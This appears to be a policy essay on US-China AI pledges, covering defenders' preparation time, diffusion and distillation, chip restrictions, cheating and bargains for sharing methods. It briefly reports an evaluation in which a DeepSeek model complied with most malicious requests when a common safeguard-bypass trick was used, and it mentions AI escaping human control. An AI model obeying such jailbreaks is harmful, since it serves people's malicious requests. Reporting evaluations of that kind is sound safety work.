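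Eight months is long enough to fix many known faults in widely used software and to warn the people who run important networks. Replacing old equipment in a power grid or developing a vaccine usually takes years. The value of a further delay depends on how much work is left. If defenders need twelve months and a capability becomes widely available after eight, they are exposed for four months, and a pledge that adds three months of delay cuts this to one. If they need five years, the same pledge only cuts their exposure from 52 months to 49. If nobody prepares, the delay only postpones the harm.

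It also matters whether the pledge bans training or only release. If two states let their developers train a dangerous model but not release it, defenders can study it and use it to find weaknesses before attackers have it. If the states ban the training, the capability may arrive even later, but defenders will have weaker tools and know less about the danger, which they would have to predict from smaller models.

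Toner admits that a buffer may be too short. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doesn't claim that preparation solves the problem of AI escaping human control, or that it protects a country from a rival with better models. Preparation would still give some protection against a cheater. The better a complier has secured its military networks, the longer a cheater with a hidden model needs to break into them, so a short lead is worth less.

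### Promises that need no scarcity

Some pledges would be useful even if every country had the same models. Two nuclear powers that keep humans in charge of launch decisions make an accidental war less likely. This benefit depends on both of them refraining from using an automatic launch system, not on whether other countries could build one.

Promises about safety practice are also useful when many states have the same AI capabilities, because a state's own AI is one of the dangers it faces. Suppose two countries each have a 10% risk of their AI causing a disaster, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one country halves its own risk by testing its models more carefully, that chance falls to 14.5%, even if the other country changes nothing.

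Keeping an AI pledge need not slow a state down much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a set of American proposals under which companies would have to publish their safety policies, protect staff who report violations, test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government about any that can. These measures take little compute away from training, so a complier would lose little ground even if its rival ignored the same rules.

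A developer that tests a model for longer before release loses sales while it waits, but a follower that trains on released models has to wait too. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap between the two countries might stay the same or even grow. The gap between the models on sale could still narrow for a time. ChinaTalk expects that American companies would lose revenue as a result, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

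Diffusion can even help with safety. Amodei argues that other companies can adopt a safety technique once somebody has published it. But they don't have to adopt it. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, so a developer that copies a capability won't necessarily copy the safeguards.

### When a third country does not sign

Two complying states can't stop a developer in a country that never made the pledge. Finke considers an agreement that NATO's members and China have signed but some weaker countries have not. It limits the compute a developer may use to train a model. Models would still improve under such a cap as data and methods got better.

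Suppose the United States and China comply, and the best laboratory in a third country has a tenth of the compute the cap allows. On the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to match a model from the day of signing falls to a tenth in about 10 months (MIRI's median) or 27 months (the central estimate of Ho and colleagues). The shorter time seems more likely here, because that laboratory can distil American and Chinese models trained at the cap.

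About a year after the signing, the laboratory publishes the weights of a model roughly as good as the best ones were at the signing. Criminals and small states can now run it without anyone's permission. The release barely changes the balance between the two signatories, since both already had models at least as good, but both lose some income to the free model.

The release defeats the pledge only if the danger lies below the cap. If a model at the cap can already help a novice make a biological weapon, two years of compliance will have delayed that danger only briefly. If the danger starts well above the cap, the release may do no harm of that kind. The third country's laboratory will then find further progress harder, because there are no public models above the cap to query and no published results from larger training runs. It will have to rely on its own ideas and a tenth of the compute.

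The cap needs to be set some way below the danger level, because anyone can train published weights further, and new techniques might push a model released just under that level over it.

The third country might also buy more chips. Finke's main example is a country that has just acquired enough for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the data centre. The four months' notice he recommends would let the signatories leave the agreement before that country caught up. He thinks they would more likely press it to join, since they believe the danger affects everyone. If that failed, they might argue that the circumstances behind their consent had changed, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties accepts in rare cases as a reason to withdraw.

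A cheating state could also help hide its work by secretly passing methods or weights to a laboratory in a third country and presenting the result as that laboratory's achievement. The complier would see a surprisingly good model from a country with few chips, and would have trouble telling whether the laboratory had stolen the technology, received help or succeeded through its own talent.

### Can cheating gain little while restraint achieves something?

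A pledge's defender may want to claim both that a cheater would gain little and that compliance is worthwhile. The first claim relies on capabilities leaking from a hidden programme, but the second fails if capabilities spread quickly from the public models of anyone who exceeds the agreed level. The two rates of spread can differ, so with each either fast or slow, there are four combinations.

| | Hidden models leak quickly | Hidden models stay hidden |
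|---|---|---|
| Public models spread quickly | A cheater's lead is short. Restraint brings only a brief delay once any outsider goes ahead. | A cheater's lead is long, and it goes on learning from the complier's public models. Restraint brings only a brief delay once any outsider goes ahead. |
| Public models spread slowly | A cheater's lead is short. Restraint keeps the capability scarce for a long time. | A cheater's lead is long. Restraint keeps the capability scarce outside the hidden programme. |

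Both claims are fully true only in the lower left. That combination is the least likely, since a secret programme should leak less than a product on sale. The upper right is the worst for a complier, because everything it publishes or sells helps the cheater, it gets nothing in return, and outsiders soon spread the capability it gave up. The upper right is also the closest to conditions in 2026, when distillation and open weights spread public models within months but neither would work on a hidden one.

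Independent discovery further undermines the complier's restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic developed models with similar hacking abilities in the same spring without copying each other, so a cheater can't count on being the only one with a capability for long if others are free to pursue it. The pledge stops the complier's laboratories from doing so, but not those in third countries. Those laboratories may therefore end the scarcity that the complier's restraint was meant to preserve, while the complier still has no model of its own.

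The two claims can both be partly true because they concern different lengths of time. Restraint is useful if public models take longer to spread than defenders need to prepare. Cheating gains little if the complier can match the hidden model before the cheater can exploit it. Suppose that defenders need four months to fix the software a new model could attack, public models take six months to spread, the complier needs nine months to match a hidden one, and the cheater needs twelve months to get into the complier's military networks. Then the pledge gives defenders enough time to fix the software, and the complier matches the hidden model three months before the cheater can get into the networks. If better secrecy stretches the nine months to eighteen, compliance still protects the software, but the cheater gets into the networks six months before the complier catches up.

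## Whether governments should block copying or preserve it

How fast AI capabilities spread depends partly on what governments allow. If the leading state blocks copying, it keeps a longer lead and can pause for longer before its rival catches up. But the rival then takes longer to recover if the leader turns out to be cheating. In Gan's model, halving diffusion gives an honest leader about three more months before a cheating follower catches up, but it also increases an honest follower's exposure to a year of cheating by about 60%.

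| Situation | Copying blocked | Copying continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both states keep the pledge | The leader stays ahead for longer | The follower closes the gap, up to the agreed limit |
| The leader cheats | The follower stays behind for longer | The follower recovers sooner once it discovers the breach |
| The follower cheats | The leader has longer to find out and respond | The follower catches up sooner |

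Blocking leaves the leader better off and the follower worse off in every row. A leader that cared only about its position after signing would therefore block all the copying it could, but it also needs the follower to sign. A follower that could not recover from a breach has good reason to refuse, or to start its own hidden programme as a precaution.

### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a 12- to 24-month lead over China if they act quickly. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres and curbed distillation, so China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done little, and Chinese models are a few months behind but spread faster through China's economy and army.

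Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models for repression and hacking, and thinks that companies in a close race test their models less before release. As evidence of weaker safety practice in China, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

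Gan's equation for the follower's speed gives a rough idea of how much copying Washington would have to stop. If the leader gains one month of progress every month, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (1 − a)/δ − ((1 − a)/δ − G₀) × e^(−δt)

where a is the speed of the follower's own research, δ the rate of diffusion and G₀ the gap at the start. About 20 months separate Anthropic's paper from the start of 2028. The two columns of results use the earlier examples of a follower six months behind (a = 0.2) and one eight months behind (a = 0.42).

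| Share of diffusion blocked | Gap after 20 months, starting from 6 | Gap after 20 months, starting from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half | 10 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 15 months | 15 months |
| All | 22 months | 20 months |

A 12-month lead looks possible if the US government can block roughly half of all diffusion, which includes published methods and departing staff as well as distillation. A 24-month lead is not possible by then, even if all copying stops, unless chip controls also slow China's own research. Anthropic wants both limits on copying and chip controls. It cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

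A longer lead makes a pause safer only if the leader uses it to pause. In May, Anthropic wanted the lead so that democracies could set the rules for AI, sell it to the world and strengthen their cyber defences. Amodei didn't propose using some of the lead to slow down until September. A Chinese official who read the May paper could reasonably conclude that Anthropic meant the lead to last.

### American measures in 2026

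Washington first responded to distillation by offering to help its own companies. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale campaigns and promised to share intelligence about them, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A Lawfare commentary called these measures underwhelming.

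Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 23 July, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, according to The Straits Times. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They also recommended defences for American companies.

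According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The token count alone can't prove that. A few billion tokens would be enough to improve a model, since DeepSeek taught its small R1 models with about 4.3 billion. But six companies' progress over nearly two years could still have come mostly from their own work.

Just Security sets out how Washington could raise the pressure in stages:

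1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exemption for talks on AI safety.
2. The president bars American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanctions the people and resellers behind the campaigns.
3. If the companies still don't stop, the Treasury freezes their assets and threatens foreign firms that supply them.

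At each stage, Washington would say what the companies must do to have the penalties lifted. This would give them a reason to change, which a permanent ban would not. But Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being blacklisted. It would also be hard to prove that a company had stopped distilling, since a distiller can look like an ordinary customer.

The restrictions announced on 16 November concern the American chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. Barik explains in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that overseas data centres now need American permission to receive certain advanced chips if the centres provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million on an official scale of processing performance, or roughly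 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 each. DeepSeek used nearly three times as much to train V3. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence.

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented overseas chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, losing a quarter would slow Chinese research by 13% and losing a third would slow it by 18%. In Gan's main example, that would add about a month to the time China needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers do more of their own research than Gan assumed, which seems likely.

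Trump has not settled on blocking chip sales to China completely. He said after the Shenzhen summit that he wanted China to get only "older chips", though he would also accept selling none. According to KJZZ, he saw a drawback in selling none because China would then make its own. In a television interview that week, he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Selling chips after a fixed delay would preserve some diffusion while keeping China behind.

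### Beijing's position

China's Commerce Ministry answered the September accusations the next day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers' own reports show them distilling Chinese models. It also objected to the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private businesses. The ministry offered talks but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

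In July, Bessent made a threat only over theft of intellectual property, and Chinese officials said in private talks that month that they were open to acting against such theft. The two governments could therefore agree to condemn fraudulent accounts even if they disagree about distillation in general. They would still have to decide what counts as theft, and according to Just Security, even American law has not settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets.

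Beijing has ways to retaliate. After the November chip rule, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where electronics and weapons makers need these metals. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the suspension was due to expire later in November.

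China's defence of copying also has limits. It has tightened travel rules for its AI researchers and proposed export controls on its best models, so it protects its own ability to learn from others more than their ability to learn from it. Washington may also add restrictions. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear an American ban on Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would do little to slow China, but it would deprive American companies of a way to learn from Chinese models, which they would need if China ever led.

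### Which restrictions cost a follower most

While a breach is secret, rules against distillation take little protection away from a follower that keeps the pledge, because it couldn't query the hidden model anyway. The rules do leave it further behind when it signs, and they slow its recovery if the cheater later puts the model on sale.

Chip restrictions set the complier back much more, since leaked methods and stolen weights are of little use without enough chips. Restrictions on travel and publication also slow its recovery and make it less likely to notice the breach at all.

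A leading state that wanted to stay ahead and still get its rival to sign a pledge could therefore keep strict rules against distillation and offer chips in return for compliance. But if the rival cheated, those chips would also speed up its hidden programme. The offer makes sense only if inspectors can see where the chips are and how they are used.

### When a leader gains by sharing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a broader version of this choice in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that publishing source code and scientific results would probably narrow the gaps between developers, making it harder for one company or government to monopolise advanced AI. But it would also leave the leader less time for safety work, because a close rival could overtake it if it slowed down. He thought openness about safety methods was more clearly beneficial.

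A narrow gap between states does less harm under a pledge, a case Bostrom was not writing about. While both sides keep the pledge, neither needs a large lead to slow down safely. The danger he described returns as soon as the pledge fails.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when a leader would choose to share. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't building bombs.

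In their model, two states repeatedly decide whether to pay for AI research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery also has a small chance of being "transformative", which ends the race with a large gain for the winner and a loss for the other. The states can race, or they can make a bargain in which the follower does no research of its own and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. If either state breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

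Both states can benefit if the leader shares its discoveries and the follower stays out of the race. The leader is sure to finish first, and only one state is causing accidents. The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for it. Sharing can work even though paying the follower to stay out would fail. If the leader paid, its lead would grow until it no longer feared a race, and it would stop paying. The follower can foresee this and would refuse the money. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain.

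The effect of the gap depends on how valuable ordinary AI advances are. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain. If they are worth too much, no bargain holds. In between, the bargain may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. If losing the race is only a quarter as harmful to the loser, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader wouldn't share at any gap because it has less to lose from a race.

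Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain without verification. In one version, the follower can do research in secret, though an accident would expose it. It sometimes still prefers to comply, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because it gets the leader's technology either way. In the other version, the follower can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader must hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but the follower can't tell a leader that has nothing new to share from one that is cheating, so the bargain may collapse even when the leader has complied.

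Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up pursuing them and gained, at their own insistence, a right to civilian nuclear technology. The record since then is mixed. Some studies they cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

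It would be hard to persuade Beijing to agree to their bargain, because the follower has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first, whereas a mutual limit on training would require both sides to stop. But their result casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that cooperation with China is most likely when the American lead is large. A large lead may make China readier to accept a bargain, but it can also make the United States less willing to keep one. The model can't be used to determine whether 12 months is too large, because nobody knows how many months of progress one of its discoveries represents.

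### Releasing know-how after a breach

A pledge could protect the follower without allowing copying all the time. Suppose the United States and China agree that if a neutral panel finds one of them has trained a model above the limit, that state must give the other its methods within two months. The methods would include the model's design, the training code, how the state prepared its data and a record of failed experiments. They would not include the weights, because sharing those would give the other state a dangerous capability at once.

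If two states start level and one trains in secret for a year before the other finds out, the complying state's exposure is 185 lead-months at Gan's diffusion rate. If the complying state receives the methods two months after the discovery and they halve the remaining gap, its exposure falls to about 139. This is a useful reduction, but 72 of those lead-months built up before the discovery, so no later release can remove them.

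The cheater would have little reason to honour the term, because it broke the pledge to get a lead and sharing its methods would give up much of the lead it had left. It might share them if refusing would hurt it more, for instance by losing it trade or chip supplies. Even then, it could leave things out. When the researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua first followed DeepSeek's published method, they fell well short of its result, even though DeepSeek was not known to be misleading anyone. A state that had kept the pledge would need weeks or months to discover that a method it had been given was false.

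The complying state could also abuse the term by claiming a breach to get its rival's secrets. The panel has to guard against this, but every month it deliberates adds to the cheater's lead.

#### A deposit with a third party

Each state could deposit an encrypted copy of its methods with a third party in advance and update it every few months, so that release would no longer depend on the cheater's goodwill. But a cheater would leave out whatever its hidden programme had found. If the United States were six months ahead at signing and then cheated for a year, China would be 18 months behind, and releasing the deposit could close at most the original six months of that gap. Two states that started level would gain almost nothing from the deposits.

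The deposit is therefore more useful as a penalty than as a means of recovery. A leader that cheated would risk losing the lead it had held legitimately, which raises C, the loss from being discovered. The penalty would deter a follower less, because a follower's deposit contains little that the leader doesn't already know.

Storing the methods in one place would also attract thieves. The two states could divide the key among five countries, so that any three of them could open the deposit together. If each custodian had an independent 10% chance of being penetrated during the life of the pledge, a thief would have about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three parts of the key, compared with 10% if a single custodian held the whole key. The same calculation applies to the risk that custodians refuse to open the deposit when they should. The real risks would be higher, since the five countries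 might use the same faulty software or give in to pressure from the same ally.

The harm from a leak depends on where the pledge sets its limit. If the limit is well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, stolen methods would help other countries and criminals reach a level that both signatories already permit. The same methods could still make a later training run above the limit cheaper for anyone with chips.

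Nobody can tell whether an encrypted deposit is complete without opening it. Inspectors could pick one recipe at random and watch its owner rerun it on a small scale in the owner's data centre. This would catch a crude fake, but it could miss a fault in a method that helps only in large training runs.

Alternatively, Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. Under a pledge, each state could give the other everything it had done more than a year earlier. Nobody would have to establish that a breach had occurred, and a state that suddenly had much less to hand over would arouse suspicion. But a follower that was secretly cheating would also receive the leader's methods. Release on breach carries less of that risk, because the leader gives nothing away while the pledge appears to hold.
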